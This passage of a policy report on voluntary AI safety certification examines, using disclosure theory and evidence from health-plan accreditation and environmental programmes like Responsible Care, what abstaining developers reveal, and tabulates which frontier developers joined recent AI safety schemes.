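Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) studied firms that must pay to disclose. Suppose customers pay each developer the score they expect it to have, and certification costs 10 in the same units. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the rule for finding the developer that is indifferent between joining and staying out. If its score is T, it keeps T − 10 by joining and receives T/2, the average score of the developers below it, by staying out. The two amounts are equal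 when T is 20.

Developers below 20 therefore stay out, and customers pay each of them 10. Customers still learn a lot when a developer stays out, because only the bottom fifth of the industry does so. But if certification cost 30, every developer below 60 would stay out, including some that were safer than average. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody would join, and customers would learn nothing from a developer staying out.

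Certification can also leave developers worse off as a group. When a certificate costs 10, four-fifths of them buy one, and their average income falls from 50 to 42. A developer at 55 keeps only 45 after paying, but it joins because it would receive 10 if it stayed out. Even fairly safe developers could therefore hope that a scheme never starts.

Jovanovic goes further and concludes that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society, so governments should subsidise sales made without disclosure. He warns that this result seems to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. The result is also a poor guide to AI certification, because certification could lead developers to improve their safeguards, which would protect people who never buy from them.

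### What happens when some firms cannot get certified

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms with bad news can hide among firms that have nothing to disclose. Suppose certification is free, but half of all developers cannot get it yet. These developers are as safe as the rest on average, and customers cannot tell which ones they are.

On a scale from 0 to 1, let t be the score below which a developer that could get certified chooses not to. The developers that cannot get certified make up half of the industry and average ½. Those that are hiding make up t/2 of the industry and average t/2. A developer at t is indifferent if its own score equals the average of everyone who is silent:

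t = (½ × ½ + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (½ + t/2)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is about 0.41. Out of 100 developers, 50 cannot get certified and about 21 more, all with scores below 41, choose not to. Customers pay each uncertified developer about 41, even though most of them had no choice about staying out.

The result depends heavily on how many developers have a genuine excuse.

| Share of developers that cannot get certified | What customers pay a silent developer | Share of silent developers that are hiding |
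|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

Dye's original example was a manager who does not know the firm's value and cannot prove that they don't know. A developer that has never measured how well its safeguards work would be in much the same position.

### Do people see through silence?

Disclosure in real markets is often incomplete. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, treats the failure of unraveling as one of its main theoretical questions. Costs and excuses partly explain this failure. It may also happen because people are too trusting.

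*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of this. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed what it was. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Showing the number was free and lying was impossible, so in theory the first player should have hidden only a 1.

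In practice, players showed high numbers and hid low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was hidden. The players with the secret numbers predicted these guesses accurately on average, so hiding a low number was often sensible. Guessers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that experience can correct the mistake. Customers of AI developers will get much less feedback than players in a laboratory, and they should not have to learn about catastrophic risks by trial and error.

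Shoppers also seem to have been too trusting about salad dressing. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used supermarket scanner data from before and after American law required nutrition labels on most foods. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not, much as the theory predicts. But the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and sales of the fattiest fell significantly after labels became compulsory. Sales should not have fallen if shoppers had already assumed the worst about those dressings.

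### The record of American health plans

The closest parallel to AI certification is the accreditation of health maintenance organizations (HMOs), American health plans that limit which doctors their members can see. In 1991 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a nonprofit, began accrediting HMOs that volunteered for a review. According to Jin's *Competition and disclosure incentives*, a plan paid a $10,000 fee and spent another $20,000 to $90,000 preparing. The committee published every result free of charge, including denials.

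By the end of 1998, only 36% of HMO plans had applied for accreditation. These plans covered 69% of HMO patients, so the ones that hadn't applied were mostly small. A customer who took a lack of accreditation as proof of poor care would probably have misjudged some small plans that found the review too expensive.

Competition also affected who joined. The health plans that disclosed first were in the most competitive areas, but by 1998 a smaller share of plans disclosed in areas with more plans. Jin argues that plans used accreditation to stand out from rivals. A plan gains less from accreditation once a rival has it. The second or third AI developer to consider a scheme might stay out for the same reason, even if its safeguards are good.

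Some good plans may also have withheld their ratings because they expected a good rating to attract people with high medical costs. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, found that unraveling had brought out a lot of information but was incomplete.

Plans that left after taking part looked much more suspicious. The committee also collected quality-of-care scores, such as how many women had received mammograms. *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2002) followed the 329 plans that published their scores in 1997. A year later, 161 (49%) had stopped. Of the 292 plans that published scores in 1998, 67 (23%) stopped the next year.

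In the first period, the odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high for plans in the bottom third for quality as for plans in the top third. In the second, they were 5.7 times as high. Just over half of the plans that withdrew still sent their scores to the committee privately, so the cost of collecting data cannot have been their main reason for withdrawing. McCormick and colleagues think many plans most likely withdrew because they feared another low score. They also note that these departures could raise the published average even if care was getting worse. Some plans with high scores withdrew as well, so withdrawing suggested poor care but did not prove it.

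### Innocent reasons to abstain

The most obvious innocent reason for an AI developer to lack a certificate is that it has nobody to apply to. As long as no state has designated an IVO, customers can't infer anything about a developer from its lack of a certificate. When the first IVOs open, they may have long waiting lists. The industry could then resemble the bottom row of the table, where customers have almost no reason to think less of a developer that doesn't present a certificate.

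Careful developers may also stay out to protect their secrets. Suppose that certification still costs half of the developers 10, but costs the other half 60 because an auditor might leak something valuable. Nobody in the second half joins, not even a developer with a perfect score. Customers would then pay an uncertified developer about 42, compared with 10 when certification cost every developer 10. The developers with the most valuable secrets could well include those with the most capable models, so outsiders might not learn much from a developer's decision to stay out in the cases where they most want to know whether it is risky.

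Legal advice can also keep developers out of certification. A lawyer who worries that an injured person could obtain an audit report may advise any client against the audit, whether or not the client expects bad findings.

A developer may also object to a particular standard because it thinks the tests measure the wrong things or the sponsor is too close to a competitor. It could lose government contracts by adopting a standard that forbade some military uses, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. A well-known developer might even worry that a basic certificate would make it look less impressive. An observer therefore needs to know which certificate a developer lacks and whether it holds a comparable one.

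Disclosing good news can hurt a firm in other ways. Jin recounts an argument by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that a cigarette company with a less addictive product might not advertise it, because doing so would remind smokers that all cigarettes are addictive. An AI developer could be similarly reluctant to advertise that its model rarely helps people make weapons. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that a high-quality firm may stay silent even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price.

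Unraveling starts because buyers pay developers that stay out less. That incentive may be weak for catastrophic risks, because most of the victims would not be customers. If customers paid only a tenth as much for safety as in the earlier examples, the safest developer would gain 5 from a certificate that cost 10. Nobody would join, so customers could learn nothing about a developer's safety from its decision to stay out, even if they all understood the theory. Courts, insurers or governments would have to reward certification instead.

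Grossman suggests that a seller can offer a warranty when quality is hard to verify. A car buyer may not be able to check how well a car was built but can easily tell if it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns looks suspicious. Warranties work less well for frontier AI. No developer could afford to guarantee compensation for a global catastrophe, so refusing to do so is weak evidence of how careful a developer is.

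### How much to infer from abstention

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often risky developers stay out than careful ones do. Suppose an observer thinks a developer has a 30% chance of being risky, then learns that it has not joined a scheme. Nine in ten risky developers stay out in each of these cases.

| Share of careful developers that also stay out | Chance that a developer that stayed out is risky |
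|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 10% | 79% |

Frontier AI is probably somewhere between the first two rows, because the schemes are new, there are few verifiers and the rewards are modest. If so, staying out might justify asking a developer some extra questions, but not treating it as dangerous. The third row would be more realistic if most comparable developers had joined, verifiers had room for more clients, and the certificate brought in substantial business.

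How a developer stayed out also matters. One that never applied may have had any of the reasons above, but one that let auditors in, saw the results and then left has shown it could manage the cost and the secrecy concerns, so poor results become a more likely explanation. In the first year of the health plan study, plans in the bottom third on a given measure were typically 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to withdraw as those in the top third. If an observer had thought a plan equally likely to be in either group, and bottom-third plans were twice as likely to withdraw, the plan's withdrawal would have made the odds two to one that it was in the bottom third rather than the top.

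### Rules that would make silence more telling

A public register could show which developers had applied, were waiting, had failed or had withdrawn, with dates and the models involved. Connecticut already requires companies' participation in its pilot to be transparent to the public. A register with this added detail would distinguish developers that could not find a verifier from those that had not looked for one. In the earlier example, the public could then tell the half of developers that had a genuine excuse from the half that did not.

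A risky developer could apply and then stay in the queue indefinitely, so the register would need to record how long each developer had waited and whether it had turned down an available verifier.

Publishing failures can deter developers from applying at all. Most HMOs never applied for accreditation while the committee was publishing its denials, though nobody knows how many would have applied if denials had been secret. Recording withdrawals seems more clearly worthwhile. For years an HMO could refuse to publish its quality scores and remain fully eligible for accreditation, so a plan with poor scores could stay accredited.

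Another approach is to check every firm but let each decide whether to display the result. Jin describes an earlier study, written with Phillip Leslie, of restaurants in Los Angeles County. The county gave every restaurant it inspected a hygiene grade on a card. Some cities required restaurants to post the card, and others left it up to them. Hygiene improved substantially in both groups of cities, and the difference between them was too small to matter much. Diners knew that a restaurant with no card in the window had received one, so it couldn't claim that it had never been graded. For AI, this approach would make the audit compulsory and only its publication voluntary, which many developers would resist.

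Legislators could also remove the innocent reasons for staying out, one at a time. Halving the cost of certification from 10 to 5 would lower the score at which developers join from 20 to 10, so those that stayed out would be a smaller group with lower scores on average. Accepting several standards would make joining easier for developers that object to one standard's sponsor, and secure audits on a developer's own premises would do the same for those with valuable secrets. Each change would bring in some careful developers, which would make staying out stronger evidence that a developer is risky.

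None of this would matter much if people didn't notice which developers had stayed out. According to a column on VoxEU, an economic policy site, policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A state could do this by publishing a register that lists both the developers it has certified and the eligible ones that have not applied. It could also invite each developer that has not applied to explain why. Many of the reasons would be hard to check, but if a developer blamed a shortage of verifiers, evidence in the register that it had turned one down would undermine that explanation.

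## Who joined voluntary environmental programmes, and did they improve?

Voluntary environmental programmes provide the longest record of which companies join schemes like AI certification and what they do afterwards. Delmas and Keller (2005) cite counts of more than 300 such programmes in the European Union and more than 200 in the United States. In the American programmes that economists have studied most, large and well-known companies were the most likely to join. Many of them polluted more than similar companies, and joining often made little difference to their pollution.

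### Separating selection from programme effects

A programme's members may differ from other companies because they were already different before they joined (a selection effect) or because the programme changed what they do (a programme effect). A simple comparison of members with non-members cannot separate the two effects.

Suppose the chemical plants that join a programme each release 100 tonnes of waste a year beforehand, and those that stay out each release 60. Five years later, the members release 80 tonnes each and the others 48. Both groups have cut their releases by 20%, perhaps because of a new law, so the programme probably achieved nothing. Someone who looked only at the members' 20% cut might call the programme a success, while someone who compared only the final figures might think it harmful, because members still release two-thirds more than the others.

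One way to isolate the programme's effect is to compare how much each group changed, as in this example. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without the programme. That assumption would be false if companies tended to join just after ordering cleaner equipment.

Researchers can also use matching, which compares each member with a non-member of similar size, products and past pollution. But they can match companies only on recorded data, which don't include how much a chief executive cares about safety.

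A third method needs an instrument, meaning something that makes a company more likely to join but affects its pollution in no other way. Suppose a government held a lottery and paid the winners' membership fees. Winners would join more often than losers, but winning would not otherwise affect their pollution. If the winners later polluted less than the losers, the programme would be the likely reason. Real studies seldom have a lottery, so researchers look for a close substitute and have to justify their choice.

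### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

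A careful company could therefore do little on its own to protect its reputation. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes set no targets for results. They required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the report. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel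 members that persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with what they would expect for its size and type of product. Members were larger than non-members, depended more on chemicals and were better known, as measured by whether business students recognised them. Members also polluted more than similar firms and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry.

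This resembles the paperwork scheme in the three-firm example, which attracted the firms with the most to lose from lawsuits. King and Lenox point out that a company accused of causing damage could use its membership to argue that it had followed common practice.

Most of the early participants already belonged to the trade association when the programme launched. Dirty companies did not rush to join afterwards, and clean ones did not leave to avoid being associated with them. In the study, 130 firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Many had presumably joined the trade association for its lobbying and other services, so the figures are a poor guide to who would choose a safety programme for its own sake. Members may also have reported their releases more thoroughly than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier.

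### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with itself over time, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the study. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

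The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the ten years of data. Progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme also led non-members to improve, and comparing members with them understates its effect.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to deal with self-selection. One set of instruments came from the same company's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, and a Dow plant in Louisiana becomes a member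 too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly clean up the Louisiana plant, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme. The argument fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to improve the Louisiana plant.

Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equalled about four years of reductions.

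The draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, estimated the increase at only 3% to 5%, which could have been due to chance. Without instruments, the same data showed a gap of about 20%. Most of that gap apparently arose because companies that found it hard to reduce pollution were more likely to be members. The size of the programme's effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version of the study found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

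### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two economists found much better results for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The study counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

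Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Members' plants also differed in many ways that affect safety, including size and pollution, so the economists again needed an instrument to estimate the effect of membership.

The study used a law that required companies to control certain hazardous air pollutants whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. Companies that released a lot of these pollutants had to pay for much of the cleanup anyway, so joining cost them less. Air-cleaning equipment should not affect whether a worker falls or a tank explodes. The study accounted for how much each plant polluted, but companies with hazardous pollutants may also handle chemicals that are more likely to cause accidents.

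Matching gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so the programme would have cut their accidents by roughly 30%. The study included only 304 accidents, so neither estimate is precise, but both suggest that the programme reduced accidents. Even the smaller one implies savings of about $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by comparing each improvement's costs and benefits to the company. A company with fewer accidents pays less for insurance and lawsuits. It can prevent some accidents by getting senior managers to pay attention, and workers have an obvious reason to cooperate. Responsible Care probably helped by making chief executives sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. To reduce pollution, a company often has to redesign its production process or buy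 expensive equipment, and most of the benefit goes to its neighbours.

AI certification may have a similar weakness, because a developer gains more from preventing data leaks that would drive away customers than from protecting strangers from a catastrophe.

### What happened when outside auditors arrived

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify its members. That October, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's findings, and the industry replied that it had already replaced its old codes with a modern management system. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) cites a federal report that credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

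Certification became compulsory for members in 2005. They had until the end of 2007 to pass and have had to renew their certificates every three years since. This change let researchers test what outside checking adds to an existing programme.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared programme members' plants with other chemical plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

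The auditors checked whether a company had a management system, not whether it polluted less. Government rules also covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to a draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Non-members had to do most of the same things by then, so certification could change less.

The early safety gains also may not have lasted. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) found that members had no significant safety advantage between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme mainly helped companies that joined early, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

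Government inspectors still seem to have trusted Responsible Care members more. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, though they were no less likely to be inspected overall. Mexico's Clean Industry Program openly offers this kind of reward, since certified companies can in effect delay inspections and possible fines (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). A regulator that relaxes its checks because of a certificate needs to know that the certificate reflects good conduct, and Responsible Care's pollution record did not justify that trust.

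### Other programmes

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The programme, called 33/50, had no penalties for companies that joined and then did nothing, but anyone could look up their releases in a public register. Seema Arora and Timothy Cason found that large companies with the biggest releases were the most likely to join.

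Economists still disagree about whether 33/50 worked. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that it led to significant cuts, even after allowing for self-selection. According to Innes and Sam, Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna later argued that this effect disappears once researchers account for changes over time. The EPA measured progress from 1988, so a company could count cuts it had made up to three years before the agency invited it to join.

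Li and colleagues list four studies that found 33/50 effective and three that did not. One of the three weighted the chemicals by their danger to health and found no improvement among members in several key industries. A company can reduce the tonnes it releases by cutting the least harmful chemicals first, and an AI developer could similarly pass more tests by fixing the easiest problems first.

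Under the Climate Challenge programme, which ran from 1995 to 2000, American electricity companies voluntarily agreed with the Department of Energy to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho found no overall difference between members' emissions and those of other companies, but companies that joined early reduced their emissions more than those that joined late. The early members had faced more political pressure in their states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association.

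The late members benefited from a good reputation that others had earned, as untrustworthy websites did with TRUSTe's seal. An evaluation of an AI scheme after its first year or two could therefore give too favourable a picture of the developers that join later. Connecticut's first evaluation of its pilot will cover only early members.

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has the best results of these programmes. Independent auditors check that a site has a system for managing its environmental effects, though the company does not have to publish their findings. Some sites sought the certificate because customers insisted. Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice* that Ford and General Motors announced in 1999 that they would require it of their main suppliers.

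Potoski and Prakash found that certified American sites reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, and Michael Toffel reached the same conclusion with a different method. Vidovic and colleagues regard these as the two most systematic comparisons. But a 2005 study by King and others found no link between certification and lower emissions.

ISO 14001 certification seems to have worked, but Responsible Care's did not, even though it was modelled on ISO 14001. Selection could explain part of the difference. Sites choose ISO 14001 individually, and the keenest probably choose it first, which even a careful study may not fully correct for. Responsible Care required all its members to get certified at about the same time. Perhaps audits help willing companies improve much more than reluctant ones. But new laws may also have left Responsible Care's auditors with less to achieve, and the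 studies cannot rule out either explanation.

In 2000, the American ski industry's trade association launched Sustainable Slopes, a set of environmental principles for ski resorts. Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon compared resorts in the western states using grades from a coalition of environmental groups. Members tended to face more federal oversight and stronger environmental demands from their states, yet they had worse grades than non-members. The grades reflect the coalition's priorities, so a resort that planned to expand could score badly even if it was well run. A later study of the programme's first five years found no evidence that members performed better overall.

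| Programme | Who joined | Outside checking | Sanction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Large, well-known and often dirtier chemical firms | None required | Expulsion, never used in the 1990s | No reduction in pollution, possibly an increase; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | The trade association's members | Audits of management systems every three years | Loss of certificate and membership | No detectable gain from certification |
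| 33/50 | Large firms with big releases | None, but a public register recorded releases | None | Disputed |
| Climate Challenge | First, electricity companies under political pressure | None | None | None overall; early members cut more than late ones |
| ISO 14001 | Individual sites, some at customers' insistence | Regular independent audits | Loss of certificate | Lower pollution in two of the better studies |
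| Sustainable Slopes | Ski resorts under government pressure | None | None | No better than non-members |

The table offers some support for outside checking, but ISO 14001 is the only clear example of its success. Responsible Care reduced accidents without any outside checks, and adding them later produced no measurable gain.

### The threat of expulsion

In 2003, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared who joined four programmes run by American trade associations for chemical makers, chemical distributors, forestry companies and textile makers. They concluded that such programmes are prone to attract the more polluting firms unless there are explicit penalties for members that break the rules.

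Expulsion is usually the harshest penalty an association can use. Fines are likely to raise concerns under competition law, and a member can escape any punishment by resigning (Lenox 2003, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*). Associations are also reluctant to expel members because they depend on membership fees.

The four associations handled their environmental codes very differently. According to Nash, textile companies could belong to their association without adopting its code, and only about a third adopted it. Many of those that did supplied clothing brands that had codes of their own. The chemical makers' association pressured members that fell behind. Some reportedly resigned, though the association said it had never expelled anyone.

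The chemical distributors were the strictest. In 1995 their association expelled three companies that refused to let an outside firm review their written policies. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits, and nine more companies lost their membership for refusing. By April 2000, auditors had checked over 120 distributors and found only three with faults serious enough to need a second visit.

So more companies left because they refused the audit than had to be audited again. The weakest distributors may have been the ones that refused, in which case the audit requirement screened members better than the audits did. Or the audits may have been easy, and the companies that refused may have objected to the cost. Outsiders could not find out which explanation was right because the association kept the expelled companies' names secret.

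Distributors accepted this regime because their suppliers were already auditing them. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check how distributors handled their products, so a distributor with many suppliers could face a series of different inspections. A single audit that all its suppliers accepted was cheaper. Nash also describes a separate study of 16 chemical companies, all of which had begun to check the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals. A handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. Responsible Care may have changed its members' business partners more than the members themselves.

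Lenox calls companies that join without improving "laggards", and companies that neither join nor improve "free riders". A laggard becomes a free rider when the association expels it. Expulsion benefits the public only if customers, insurers or regulators then treat the company worse, or if the threat of expulsion persuades other members to improve.

### How far the record applies to frontier AI

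Companies with a lot to lose from their industry's bad name were the most likely to join Responsible Care. Nearly all frontier developers are large and well known, so most should feel similar pressure to join a certification programme. The pressure may be strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI. King and Lenox give the example of General Electric, which made a lot of chemicals but was not widely thought of as a chemical company. Google and Meta could likewise have less at stake in the AI industry's reputation because they also have large advertising businesses.

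Unlike most chemical makers, AI developers also have products that the public knows by name. Nash observes that industries with environmental codes tend to sell to other companies, and that the public lumps their members together. Millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so a careful developer has a better chance of protecting its own reputation without joining a programme. It could still suffer if a rival's accident led to strict new laws for everyone.

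The closest industrial parallel may be nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful. Like frontier AI, the industry had few companies, but regulation limited competition between them. The institute could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Frontier developers compete much harder, and no American agency licenses their models as the commission licenses reactors.

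Evaluating an AI scheme would be much harder than evaluating Responsible Care. Researchers need both members and non-members, and preferably companies that join at different times. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, almost every firm tends to join at once. If all the frontier developers joined in the same year, there would be no similar companies outside the scheme to compare them with. Even if only half joined, each group would contain perhaps three companies, too few for matching or instrumental variables to help much.

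Researchers would also have nothing like the Toxics Release Inventory, which gave King and Lenox ten years of plant-by-plant figures that companies had to report whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. They warn that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. AI developers publish test results, but they choose many of the tests themselves and change them from one model to the next. There is also no agreed unit for measuring AI risk that is comparable to the weight of a chemical released.

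The most serious harms may be too rare to show whether certification reduces them. The study of chemical accidents drew on 23,780 plant-years of data, where a plant-year is one plant observed for one year. Six frontier developers would need almost 4,000 years to provide as many observations. Suppose that three of the six get certified, and that certification halves a developer's yearly risk of a major accident from 4% to 2%. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents would be about 0.6 among the certified developers and 1.2 among the others. There would be a 29% chance that the uncertified developers had no accidents, in which case the scheme would look useless despite having halved the risk.

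Researchers could count minor incidents instead, since they are more common, but fewer data leaks or chatbot errors at certified developers would not show that their models had become less likely to cause a catastrophe. A company can improve on one kind of harm and not on another. Responsible Care, for example, reduced accidents without reducing pollution.

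## Which frontier developers have joined voluntary schemes so far?

Frontier developers have joined most of the voluntary schemes that Western governments have offered them, and have rarely refused outright. These schemes are public pledges, a code of practice and agreements to allow testing, not certification. But they involve the same companies that would decide whether to seek certification, so they are more direct evidence than the record of chemical plants and ski resorts.

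### Who signed what

In July 2023, seven American companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, such as testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports that Nvidia and seven other companies joined in a second round. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. Four more companies later made the same promise.

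The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, tests models under agreements with individual developers. The newest scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code | CAISI testing | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
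| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Holding out in June 2026 | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | No | Yes | One chapter of three | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | Attended, did not sign |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, joined later | No | None known | Yes |
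| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | None known | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | None known | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | None known | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | None known | No |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | None known | No |

The organisers of the 2023 pledges, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code published lists of who joined, and the accord itself lists its signatories. The CAISI column is less certain because it relies on announcements and press reports. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, appears on most of the lists under its old name, xAI.

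Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined all five schemes. The table has 31 gaps, including SpaceXAI's for the EU Code, of which it signed only one chapter. Developers seem to have declined all or part of an offer in only five of these cases: Meta and SpaceXAI on the EU Code, Meta on federal testing, and Microsoft and Amazon on the accord.

Another five gaps exist because Nvidia and the four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu) have not signed the EU Code. They could have, since any provider of a general-purpose model can sign by submitting a form. They may have few European customers, or they may prefer to demonstrate compliance with the law in another way.

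In the remaining 21 cases, it is unclear whether anyone asked the developer to join. The American pledges were mainly for American companies, which explains most of the gaps for Mistral, a French developer, and for the Chinese developers. Other gaps are due to timing, since xAI had announced its formation only nine days before the first companies made their pledges in July 2023, and DeepSeek was founded that month.

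Companies missing from Western lists may still have made safety commitments elsewhere. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Governments can also test some models without the developer's consent. CAISI was able to evaluate DeepSeek's models because anyone can download them, and it published the evaluation in September 2025.

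### What signing the EU Code gives a developer

The EU Code comes closest of the five schemes to what certification would offer developers, because signing it brings a legal advantage. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to document their general-purpose models and respect copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also manage "systemic risks", including the risks that a model helps people make weapons or that humans lose control of it. The Code has a chapter on each of these duties: transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

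A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories "streamlined compliance". They also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code.

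At the launch, the Commission said it would treat signatories that fell short in the first year as acting in good faith, and that it might take their commitments into account when setting a fine. It warned that companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they were complying.

In return, signatories to the safety chapter must normally let independent evaluators test their most advanced models, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office.

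Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 names, plus xAI. Many of them are small companies that do not train frontier models, so the length of the list is a poor measure of how much of the risk the Code covers.

### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act required. He also pointed out that more than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act.

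These objections could be sincere. If a code goes beyond the law, regulators may hold developers that sign it to the extra duties. But the Act still required Meta to manage systemic risks if its models were advanced enough, and by refusing to sign, Meta gave up the easiest way to prove that it had done so. In terms of the participation condition, Meta decided that the extra duties outweighed the saving in paperwork, or that a public refusal would help it campaign for weaker rules.

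xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and Code would seriously harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Commission's page notes that xAI must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

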